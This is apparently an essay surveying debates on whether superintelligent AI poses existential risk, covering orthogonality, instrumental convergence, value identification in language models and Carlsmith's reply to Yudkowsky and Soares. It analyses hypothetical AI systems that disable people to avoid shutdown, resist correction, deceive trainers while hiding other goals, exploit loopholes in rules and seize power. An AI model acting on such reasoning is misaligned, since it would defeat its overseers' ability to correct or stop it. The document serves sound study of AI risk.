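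Russell had a similar argument online in autumn 2019 with Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They had written that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Russell replied with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell gave no figures in the exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person intervenes:

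- leave the person alone: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- press the button: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot presses the button, although nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. Zador objected that killing people is risky because others may retaliate. If pressing the button carries a 5% chance that somebody else stops the robot, pressing it scores only 0.95, and the robot leaves the person alone. Russell complained that this changed the problem. His example shows that a machine can attack someone without any desire for power, but it doesn't show how often an attack would be the best plan.

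LeCun also thought that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell pointed out that LeCun's own employer, Facebook, had set its platform to maximise clicks and later dropped that objective. He wrote that the platform, though not "super-smart", was "super-powerful" because it reached billions of people for hours every day.

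### The Munk debate

Russell and Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). Russell supported the motion that pursuing "true AI" is "one of the great existential risks of our time", meaning a risk that could end humanity. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, he compared a machine with a fixed objective to King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his family to gold. Mitchell answered that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term threat. She was more worried about surveillance, biased systems and the use of untrustworthy systems.

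Much of the debate was about the word "intelligence", according to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. In the listener's paraphrase, Mitchell imagined a general-purpose AI that used all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. She said such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to credit it with "superhuman intelligence". Russell replied that a powerful system could have beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down in advance everything we mean by "good".

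The listener concluded that Russell and Mitchell did not really disagree about machines. Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future flexibly, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful. The listener thinks ordinary English allows both uses. We might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursues a short-sighted goal very effectively, yet readily call a dog or horse intelligent if it is in tune with us.

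The listener is right that if a machine is burning up the universe, it hardly matters whether it deserves to be called intelligent. But Mitchell also wrote in 2019 that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgement, which suggests that a machine lacking them would never become capable enough to control so much energy. This prediction could be false however anyone uses the word "intelligent".

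A comment below the listener's post identifies another possible gap. A capable AI may well distinguish what people say from what they mean when it follows an instruction, but that does not mean it would examine its own training the same way and correct its goals wherever they differ from what its makers wanted. People sometimes learn that their parents hoped they would have different goals, and keep their own anyway.

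### Müller and Cannon's objection

A few months after the debate, two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology argued that the case for existential risk itself depends on an ambiguity in this word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. *Singularity claim:* superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
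2. *Orthogonality thesis:* any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. *Conclusion:* superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim requires *general intelligence*, the full range of human mental ability, including the ability to reflect on one's own goals. They take Bostrom's superintelligence to be the human kind of intelligence, only more of it. The orthogonality thesis requires *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill in finding means to given ends without judging the ends. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through (an "equivocation") is invalid. For example, banks lend money and rivers have banks, but it doesn't follow that part of every river lends money.

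The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon try both, and think that each makes one of the premises doubtful.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds if intelligence is general. People reflect on their goals, often because two goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more. They also reflect on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon expect a mind far beyond ours to be able to do the same. They think it would take substantial new arguments to show that such a mind could not reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the result, since people sometimes reflect, revise and act.

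They doubt that the singularity claim holds if intelligence is only instrumental. AlphaGo plays Go better than anyone, but it threatens nobody because it does not represent a world beyond the board. Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that seeks electricity and computing power, and might even kill people, to play better. To do that, it would have to consider a wider *frame*, meaning a view of what is relevant that extends beyond the game. An adult playing chess with a small child does this when they realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and so lets the child win.

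They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that once a machine can widen its view of the problem like this, it is arbitrary to assume that it will never question its own goal. They illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, "AlphaGo+++". The table paraphrases some of the thoughts they list.

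| Thoughts the machine is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than winning at Go |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

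Müller and Cannon conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough to produce existential risk and narrow enough to rule out ethical reflection. They still think badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and they say they may have missed a sound argument.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström, of Chalmers University of Technology, answered two months after the paper appeared. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He takes the four ways of resisting Müller and Cannon in turn:

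- *The machine cannot reflect on its goals.* Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever thinking people can do.
- *It can, but does not.* He leaves this open. The machine would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as steps towards something else. How often it would examine its final goal may depend on its design.
- *It reflects, but never revises its final goal.* He thinks this is nearly right.
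- *It revises its goal, but does not act on the new one.* He rejects this because an AI's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve.

He defends the third answer by arguing that a machine needs a standard for choosing between goals. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal has not changed yet, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each will lead to. By that standard, it should normally keep its goal.

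One exception appears in a story by Häggström, in which a stronger AI captures the machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If the machine obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden. The figures in the first row of the table below are invented.

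| Situation | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if it changes its goal | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | Keep |
| The stronger AI makes its offer | About 0 | 10¹⁷ | Change |

The machine uses the same standard in both rows. It can reflect on its goal, and even give it up, without evaluating whether paperclips are worth having.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine a similar claim and finds that even if an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them. This supports Häggström's reasoning, but it is weaker than his conclusion that such a machine would "rarely or never" change its goal outside special situations.

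Häggström also explains why AlphaGo+++ might be able to consider the thoughts in the right-hand column without concluding that they are true. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe it. He argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for AlphaGo+++, because to it negative utility means winning fewer games.

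This is the least convincing step in Häggström's reply. Müller and Cannon did not mean that killing everyone would lose games of Go, and a superintelligence would know what they meant. Häggström gives a better answer later in the paper, where he supposes that the machine works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. It could accept either as true and answer "so what", because its goal is to win at Go.

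### Is instrumental intelligence enough to overpower people?

Müller and Cannon are right that a Go program that knows only the board is harmless, but a machine can take a much wider view of its means without questioning its end. Their general, for example, makes an instrumental decision when she gives up a battle to help win the war. She never asks in the story whether her side ought to be fighting. The line between the two columns of thoughts is also not arbitrary, since those on the left help the machine predict what will make it win, while those on the right concern whether winning matters or how it ought to win.

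Häggström goes further and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal. Even skill in ethics could help a paperclip machine win people's trust. That is true, but an ability that serves an agent's goals can also change them. A spy may study a foreign religion to pass as a believer and end up converted. Ethical reasoning might likewise be useful to the machine and still change its goals.

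A machine also doesn't have to surpass people at everything to overpower them. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, but that this is "cold comfort" to them because they survive only if we allow it. LeCun pointed out that a virus is "infinitely less intelligent than you" but can still kill you. He meant that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to attack, but his example also counts against the idea that only a mind like ours could threaten us.

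But viruses and social media platforms do not outwit people who are trying to stop them. When Facebook decided that clicks were the wrong objective, it replaced them. To keep its goal against organised opposition, a machine would have to anticipate its opponents' actions. Müller and Cannon mention a concern that this would require understanding people's intentions and ethical reflections, although they set it aside for the sake of argument. Predicting ethical reflection is different from engaging in it. A commander who does not share the enemy's religion may still correctly predict that the enemy will not attack on a holy day.

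So instrumental intelligence could be enough if it is broad and includes a good model of people, which would make it far more than a better AlphaGo.

### Does reflecting on a goal give a reason to drop it?

Cannon presented the paper in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and asked readers to look for mistakes. Several of them argued that people revise their goals because they have many conflicting desires. One gave the example of a person who wants chocolate, reads how much fat it contains and decides against it. The new information matters only because the person already wanted to be thin. On this account, the sand-counter could stop because counting was tedious or because other people mattered more, but a machine whose only goal was to count sand would have no such reason.

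Another reader made up a story in which AlphaGo+++'s thoughts would seem reasonable to us. You discover that you are living in a simulation full of unconscious characters, and that somebody has locked up everyone on Earth in secret prisons. The captors will free everybody if white wins a certain game of Go, but will torture them all for ever, including your children, if black wins. You would bribe the character playing black, seize any power that might help and refuse to let anyone turn you off. If somebody told you that it is more honourable to win by better play, you would understand but not be moved. AlphaGo+++ has no such good reason, but it could be equally unmoved because it cares only about Go.

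Reflection also leads people in different directions. One commenter pointed out that a parent playing chess with a child might decide to let the child win, or to play to win because the child needs to learn that the world is hard. Another noted that generally intelligent humans have pursued goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating whole peoples. Müller, who posted as VCM, said one might assume the results of reflection would not be random. A reader replied that this was not enough, because machines might systematically come to see humans as evil. Müller also acknowledged that he and Cannon had no theory of how one judges goals.

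That is a serious gap, because their argument needs reflection to lead somewhere safe, but Häggström's argument has a gap too. He assumes a machine with one stable final goal, then shows that it would protect that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip machine could not recognise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, its real goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He could explain away any change of mind this way, and he admits that his reasoning has "a bit of circularity".

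Real machines may not have a single stable goal to protect. The CoinRun agent did not, since the part that chose its moves carried on past the places its other part rated most highly. One reader offered AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an extremely capable agent, as proof that a powerful planner can keep a narrow goal. AIXI-tl would need too much computation to exist in our universe, but its simplicity makes its behaviour easy to analyse. Another reader objected that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, and Müller and Cannon had already noted that such designs leave no room to revise the reward. The example therefore supports the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but it does not show whether an agent that could reflect on its goal would keep it.

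### By what standard?

Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that no goal is better than any other. That would rescue the orthogonality thesis, but they say the thesis's defenders would then have to admit that human extinction is bad only by the defenders' own standards, and that they cannot discuss the matter with someone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that objective moral truths exist, yet says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

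He accepts that objective morality could defeat most of his argument, but only if three things are true. Moral truths must exist independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel such an agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each part of it. If someone gave the first part a 60% chance of being true, and each later part a 60% chance given the earlier ones, all three would hold with a probability of

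0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%.

These invented figures illustrate Häggström's conclusion that this possibility should lower our estimate of the risk, but not to zero. The third part is the moral counterpart of the claim Russell rejects, that a machine will act on its knowledge of what people want.

Even then, the true morality might not favour humans. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure has value. If that were true, a machine that acted on it would have strong reasons to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are inefficient at this, so they would be converted too. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that view.

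Engineers could also supply a standard that makes reflection useful. The design of Russell's proposed machine would give it a reason to change its plans if it learned that people value ecosystems, and greater intelligence would help it use that evidence.

### What survives without the word "intelligence"

*Intelligence* may be a poor term for what the orthogonality thesis is about. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* says that the word has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better. Russell defines power, within the standard model, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. If we replace "intelligence" throughout with "ability to achieve goals", the argument becomes:

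1. People may build a machine that is far better than they are at achieving goals in nearly all circumstances, even when they try to stop it.
2. Nearly any level of this ability could in principle go with nearly any final goal.
3. So the ability alone does not guarantee that the machine's goal will be compatible with human survival.

This version does not equivocate, because it refers to the same ability throughout. It also makes no claim about which thoughts a machine can have. Müller wrote on LessWrong that he and Cannon interpret the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent *cannot consider* whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. The reader's interpretation fits Bostrom better, because his thesis is about combinations of intelligence and goals.

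But the conclusion is now weaker than the one Müller and Cannon attacked. Like Bostrom's thesis, it means that safety is not guaranteed, but it does not establish how likely bad goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk make a different switch, from a thesis about what is theoretically possible to a stronger one that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

A LessWrong reader pointed out that much of the worry comes from a further argument, that human values are fragile and a machine that gets them slightly wrong could do terrible harm. Müller and Cannon's two premises do not include this argument. Another reader said that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller agreed that the argument for AI risk might not need the stronger claim.

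The rewritten argument avoids Mitchell's objection to calling the universe-burning machine intelligent, but not her prediction about machines, which bears on the first premise. If the ability to defeat determined human opposition always comes with common sense and social judgement, nobody will build a literal-minded machine with that ability. That would not settle whether the machine's social judgement influenced its goals.

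### Can a machine learn strategy without social judgement?

Russell observes that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan at all, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. People have both abilities, but engineers built them separately. This makes it plausible that strategic skill and social judgement can also exist separately, but it doesn't prove it, because neither program has to operate in the open world against people who are trying to thwart it.

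Researchers could help answer the question by training agents to plan, bluff and bargain against people, rewarding them only for winning, and then testing whether they can tell what somebody meant by an ambiguous request. If every agent that became hard to beat also did well on the requests, that would support Mitchell's view. If some became hard to beat but still misread simple requests, a powerful but literal-minded strategist would seem more plausible. Researchers could also train social judgement directly and see whether strategy improved, or damage one ability and see whether the other survived.

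The choice of contest would matter. A Go player can succeed by assuming that the opponent wants to win, but a negotiator who misjudges what the other side wants will get bad deals. Training in negotiation is therefore more likely to produce social judgement, and negotiating is also closer to what a machine would need to do to overcome human resistance. To test whether the agents also act on what they understand, the experimenters would have to give them requests they clearly understood and put them at a disadvantage for doing what the person meant.

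## 2022–2025: What instruction-following language models did to the argument

Müller, Cannon and Häggström argued about imaginary Go champions and paperclip makers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people could type a request in ordinary English and usually get what they meant. Some critics of MIRI thought this refuted the old stories about literal-minded machines. MIRI's researchers said they would have expected this from a clever machine, and that it did not change the danger. Much of the disagreement depends on how such a system learns to follow instructions.

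### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is first trained to predict text. It reads an enormous amount of human writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the piece that came next. The penalty for each guess is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text runs "She had burned her hand, so she held it under the cold" and the next word is "tap". A model that gave "tap" a probability of 0.05 gets a penalty of 3.0, while one that gave it 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69. Nobody tells the model that burns hurt or that cold water helps, but a model that has picked this up from other text makes better guesses.

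At this stage the model only continues text. If someone types "How do I get coffee out of a white shirt?", it may produce an answer or more questions about laundry. The developers therefore have people write good answers to thousands of requests, and train the model to predict those answers. The training method is the same as before, but the text now shows an assistant doing what somebody asked.

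Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score, s, that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before. In constitutional AI, a model makes many of the comparisons instead of people.

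The objective in this last step is the reward model's score. In the boat race, the objective was a count of targets, but the reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model and can draw on everything that model learned about stains, burns and manners. It can still contain specification errors. If people tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will learn to give the confident answer a higher score.

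### Concepts before motives

A language model has a detailed concept of honesty or helpfulness before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful. Bensinger assumed the opposite order in his argument about the genie that knows but doesn't care, with programmers writing values into a seed AI before it could understand them.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on wishes described the old view as a paradox. A machine has to understand people before it can care about them, but a machine clever enough to understand them would already be clever enough to kill them. The reader thought language models had resolved the paradox because they understand people while still too weak to do much harm, so engineers can use that understanding as a training target and correct their mistakes.

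The new order does not guarantee that a model has the right motive, since training still rewards only its answers. The same reader suggested that good answers could come from deception, real concern or a sort of detachment.

### Barnett's argument about value identification

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument is about *value identification*, which means obtaining a usable function or judge that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as people do. He explicitly denies claiming that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, though people often misread him that way.

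GPT-4 gave reasonable answers when Barnett asked it ethical questions, and it generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He expected that programmers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answer as an adequate "human value function". This requires more than a machine that understands human values, because such a machine might lie about them or refuse to answer. Barnett offered to bet that near-future systems would distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people.

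Barnett then tried to show that MIRI had expected this to be difficult. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". MIRI's 2017 research agenda describes a machine that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. It says that it is implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a machine-readable form, and proposes that machines learn values from data instead. In his talk about Mickey's broom, Soares marked two tasks as critical: learning the right objective and making sure that the machine pursues it. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both to be difficult, and that success at the first should therefore count as progress.

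Such a judge would help with the broom, where Mickey's program went wrong because he forgot to include a penalty for flooding. If the program could describe the likely result of each plan to a model like GPT-4 and ask for a score, Mickey would not have to remember floods, cellars or neighbours. Endless pouring would get a very low score, and the program would choose to pour one bucket.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people. In the comments, he called getting a machine to adopt the right goal the "hard part" and said nobody had solved it.

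### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of wishes matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, a different and much harder task than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a device would need ball bearings if anybody could build it, but progress on them should not make anyone much more hopeful of building one.

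Barnett complained that this answered a claim he had not made, and he was largely right. But Yudkowsky also rejected the judge that Barnett described, saying he would not put a language model's predictions about moral conversation in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give the machine narrower values, such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction, but he thought the training text lacked these because people do not live by them. A reader objected that people do write about such ideas, and that "keep doing what these people say" already covers much of what accepting correction means.

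When Barnett explained his point again, Bensinger answered that MIRI had never considered a usable value function an important part of the problem. Barnett then cited a passage from Arbital, a website that explained MIRI's ideas. It describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and calculates how valuable that universe truly is to us. According to the passage, having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", which counts against Bensinger's answer. However, the passage goes on to discuss what humanity would want after far more knowledge and reflection, so the function may be much better than an ordinary person's judgement.

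One reader thought much of the confusion came from two meanings of "human values". Barnett used the phrase to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI's writers often meant what people would conclude if they knew more, thought much longer and invented new moral ideas. GPT-4 could report the first fairly well, but working out the second might be as hard as original scientific research. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had himself recommended building a machine for limited tasks first, and that such a task, like curing cancer without killing the patients, does not require a complete theory of what is good.

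Soares wrote that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when something very powerful optimises for them, rather than knowing whom to call when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He did not think ordinary people could find such concepts directly either, so in his view a judge as good as a person would not be good enough.

A judge that is safe to use with a weak planner can be unsafe with a stronger one, because a planner that compares more plans is more likely to find the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives full marks to one terrible plan in every million. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 0.001% chance of meeting one of these mistakes. A planner that compares ten million will find about ten, and it will choose one of them if no good plan scores as highly.

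One of MIRI's defenders pointed out that people have the same weakness. "Call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction, but so is "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that being able to phone someone solves the problem of controlling a superintelligence. A critic answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's own reasoning and have all the machine's information about the decision. That would remove some of the judge's mistakes, but a fault in the model's concepts would then affect both the plan and the verdict on it.

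Langosco, one of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiments, thought Barnett had defined the problem in a way that made solving it trivial and of little help. He asked for one example of how the whole problem had become easier. Another participant in the discussion suggested making a system reason in written English, so that people could read its reasoning before it acted. This works only if the system writes down the reasoning that determines its actions, but it is a practical use of language that was not available when the earlier stories were written.

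Bensinger also argued that good preferences would remain hard to instil even after prediction became easy because, as he had said in 2013, the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A critic answered that training can penalise bad conduct as heavily as false statements, for instance if half of the examples test how the model treats people. Bensinger replied with an example in which engineers want a machine to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Training instead produces one that wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds for now will help it do so. Because it makes diamonds just as the engineers hoped, nothing corrects its goal. The critic's answer therefore applies only to preferences that show in the machine's behaviour.

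A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language, and restated his case more strongly. Around 2015, he said, people commonly expected an AI to follow a slightly faulty goal exactly, and they often illustrated this with an English instruction that the machine took too literally. Language models, by contrast, typically both understand what the user meant and carry it out.

This is good evidence against the old stories in which a machine follows the literal wording of an instruction, the stories Loosemore objected to most. But there are exceptions. For about a year, one user asked ChatGPT every week for a poem that did not rhyme. It nearly always wrote one that did, although it could explain what rhyme was and point out which of its words rhymed. An older model with much less training on human preferences could write unrhymed verse. The user concluded that training had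 somehow made the newer model favour rhyme, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. A rhyming poem is harmless, but the request was unambiguous and the model did not fail because it misunderstood.

### The alien actress

Zack Davis set out the disagreement more clearly in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a dialogue between the pessimistic Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Simplicia considers language models "a statistical mirror of human common sense". She mentions SayCan, a system in which a language model turns "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot: find the sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user. The model learned these steps from text about what people do, rather than by searching every possible way to raise a score.

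Doomimir asks her to imagine an intelligent alien whom somebody has captured and forced to act in a play. The alien can learn to speak and dance just as the director wants. But a script that calls the alien's character obedient is no comfort to a director who worries that the alien will rebel after the show.

Simplicia answers that the alien had her own goals before anyone gave her a script, whereas a network had no chance to acquire goals before training. A reader of *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* went further, objecting that the metaphor assumes a little agent hidden inside GPT-4, with goals different from those of the characters it plays. The objection is fair, because Doomimir has to prove that such an agent exists. But a network can acquire lasting tendencies of its own during training, as the CoinRun agent did, without anyone inserting an agent into it.

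Simplicia also answers Yudkowsky's old calculation about how many rules fit a set of examples. Researchers have trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 makes 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. A network trained on 80% of them could fill in the remaining 696 or so in about 59^696 ways, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Only one is correct, yet the network learns to add and gets the remaining sums right. Training strongly favours some rules over others, and here it favours the one the researchers wanted.

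Addition is an unusually easy case, though, because no other simple rule fits most of the sums. When a model is trained on human approval, at least two simple rules may fit the data, "do what people want" and "do what the judges will approve of", and these agree in nearly every training example.

Doomimir warns that a powerful planner would find ways to fool a language model acting as judge, as it would a person. Simplicia asks whether anyone needs a planner that powerful. Many cheap, clever language models that stay in character might be enough to transform research and help people defend themselves against worse machines. She accepts that obedience could break down in a much more capable system, just as a servant with magical powers who loved taking orders might use those powers to make her master bossier. She asks when this would start to happen, and in what kind of system.

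Her own evidence is weaker than she thinks in one respect. She told GPT-4 that she needed to shut it down to adjust its goals, and it agreed. A response to *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* points out that nobody was trying to shut anything down. She and GPT-4 had only exchanged messages about it. Testing whether a system accepts being switched off requires trying to switch it off when it has some way to prevent this.

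### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien drives

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares no longer gave much attention to the possibility that a machine would get human values almost right. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that present methods will not even get that close. Engineers train a neural network until it behaves well rather than designing its motives, and training keeps whatever internal drives happen to produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be a complicated mix of strange drives that stop matching what people wanted once the system is outside its training conditions.

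They compare this with human taste. Evolution gave people a liking for sugar and fat because these were useful at the time, and people later invented ice cream. Someone who knew only that evolution had favoured good nutrition would not have predicted ice cream. A superintelligence could invent far more, so it would constantly find new ways to satisfy its drives, and they expect the best of those ways to have little to do with humans.

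Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain why such a machine would want to take over. They reason that among so many drives at least one will probably be open-ended, so the machine can always satisfy it a little better by "using up a little more matter and energy". Mickey's broom had the same problem with filling its cauldron, but nobody wrote down this machine's objective, and nobody may know what it is.

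### Must a safe machine have human motives?

Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, replied to the book in an essay on whether alien motives make an AI unsafe. He begins by doubting that the motives will be so alien. A language model needs concepts such as "honesty" and "harmlessness" very early in its training. He grants that it could have these concepts without being motivated by them, but thinks their early presence makes them more likely to shape its motives. Evolution could not have shaped human motives around the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because humans had no such concept until recently.

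A comment on Barnett's essay points out that this argument is limited because a better model of the world makes *every* goal easier to learn, including the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that training favours goals with short descriptions, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If "be honest" takes 20 bits and "say what the judges will believe" takes 15, the second is 2⁵ = 32 times more likely. If a better model of the world cuts these to 10 bits and 5, the ratio is still 32. Learning concepts early helps only if it makes the right goal easier to learn *relative to its rivals*. It may well do so, since people write about honesty far more often than about the habits of AI raters, but establishing this requires comparing the concepts as well as showing that the right one is present.

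Carlsmith's main argument does not depend on the AI having human-like motives. He accepts that if a machine optimises the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result may be worthless to us. He wants instead a machine that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to deceive people, resist being shut down or seize power. Such a machine has to recognise forbidden actions, which is more like sorting pictures than creating a perfect world. Image classifiers recognise most new photographs of cats, even though they do not see cats exactly as people do and some altered pictures fool them that would not fool a person.

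He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second AI may still reject every dangerous lie it has a chance to tell. Humans do not agree exactly about honesty either. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, you can't conclude that Bob will lie in it just because he would judge a few bizarre cases differently.

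Much depends on how a machine uses the concept. In an invented example, a company's AI has to choose how to report the accounts, and it rates each plan for schmonesty from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Honesty, as people judge it | Schmonesty, as the AI judges it | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish clear, accurate accounts | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Publish forged accounts | 0.05 | 0.15 | 50 |
| Publish ten million unsorted receipts | 0.40 | 0.99 | 2 |

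An AI that *maximises* schmonesty publishes the receipts, because it pushes schmonesty to the point where it differs most from our concept of honesty. An AI that uses schmonesty as a *filter* rejects any plan that scores below 0.5 and takes the most profitable one left, so it publishes the accurate accounts, as a person who cared about real honesty would have done.

If the options also include a plan to publish figures that are literally true but arranged to mislead, with an honesty of 0.30, a schmonesty of 0.60 and a profit of 40, that plan passes the AI's filter and the AI chooses it. Writers on AI safety call this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If engineers forbid one harmful route to a goal, a machine that pursues the goal strongly enough may find another that the rule does not cover. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and notes that it also affects machines with human-like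 concepts, since even a perfectly honest machine might find a way to take over without being dishonest.

Carlsmith thinks the book is too quick to conclude that a machine with *some* open-ended drive would try to take over. The machine may also be fairly content with the legitimate options, dislike the steps a takeover would require, or fear the consequences of failure. An open-ended drive would outweigh all of these only if taking over had almost no downside. That might be true for a vastly superior machine, but engineers can limit what a less capable one can do. He hopes that machines of intermediate ability, if they follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

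The machine he describes checks whether each action follows its instructions, rather than trying to maximise the amount of instruction-following in the world. It therefore obeys an order to shut down, even though it will then follow no more instructions. Similarly, a person with a strict rule against lying might refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. But people will also want machines that pursue distant results, such as making money over ten years, and a rule against breaking the law makes that harder. The machine's skill at getting results will work against its reasons for restraint. It may override those reasons if they are too weak, or become too cautious to be useful if they are too strong.

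He also makes larger concessions. He finds it plausible that AI motives will be quite alien and will lead to strange behaviour in many realistic situations. Alien motives are harder to predict, which makes it less certain that good behaviour will continue in new conditions. A machine might behave well only while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave, something an image classifier never does. Mistakes with powerful AI could do far more harm than misclassifying an image. He calls relying on smarter-than-human machines with strange drives to reject power over people "extremely dangerous", and wants researchers to use early systems to find a better method before anyone has to depend on this one.

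The disagreement is therefore narrower than the book's title suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue plausibly that training will not produce exactly the intended motives, and Carlsmith mostly agrees. To show that disaster follows, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that slightly different motives, which produced the same behaviour in training, will usually lead a capable machine to seize power when it can. Carlsmith says he has not seen anyone argue for this properly. His own case has a similar gap, because a machine that recognises new cats may still fail to recognise new kinds of betrayal.

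### What would count as evidence?

Carlsmith complains that pessimists often treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence but not its good behaviour. Suppose you think a troubling incident has a 60% chance in a given year if models have alien drives, and a 30% chance if they do not. An incident should double your odds that the drives are alien (0.6 / 0.3), and a year without one should multiply those odds by about 0.57 (0.4 / 0.7). Somebody who expected no incidents from weak models in either case can consistently ignore years without incidents, but cannot then treat an incident as confirmation of alien drives.

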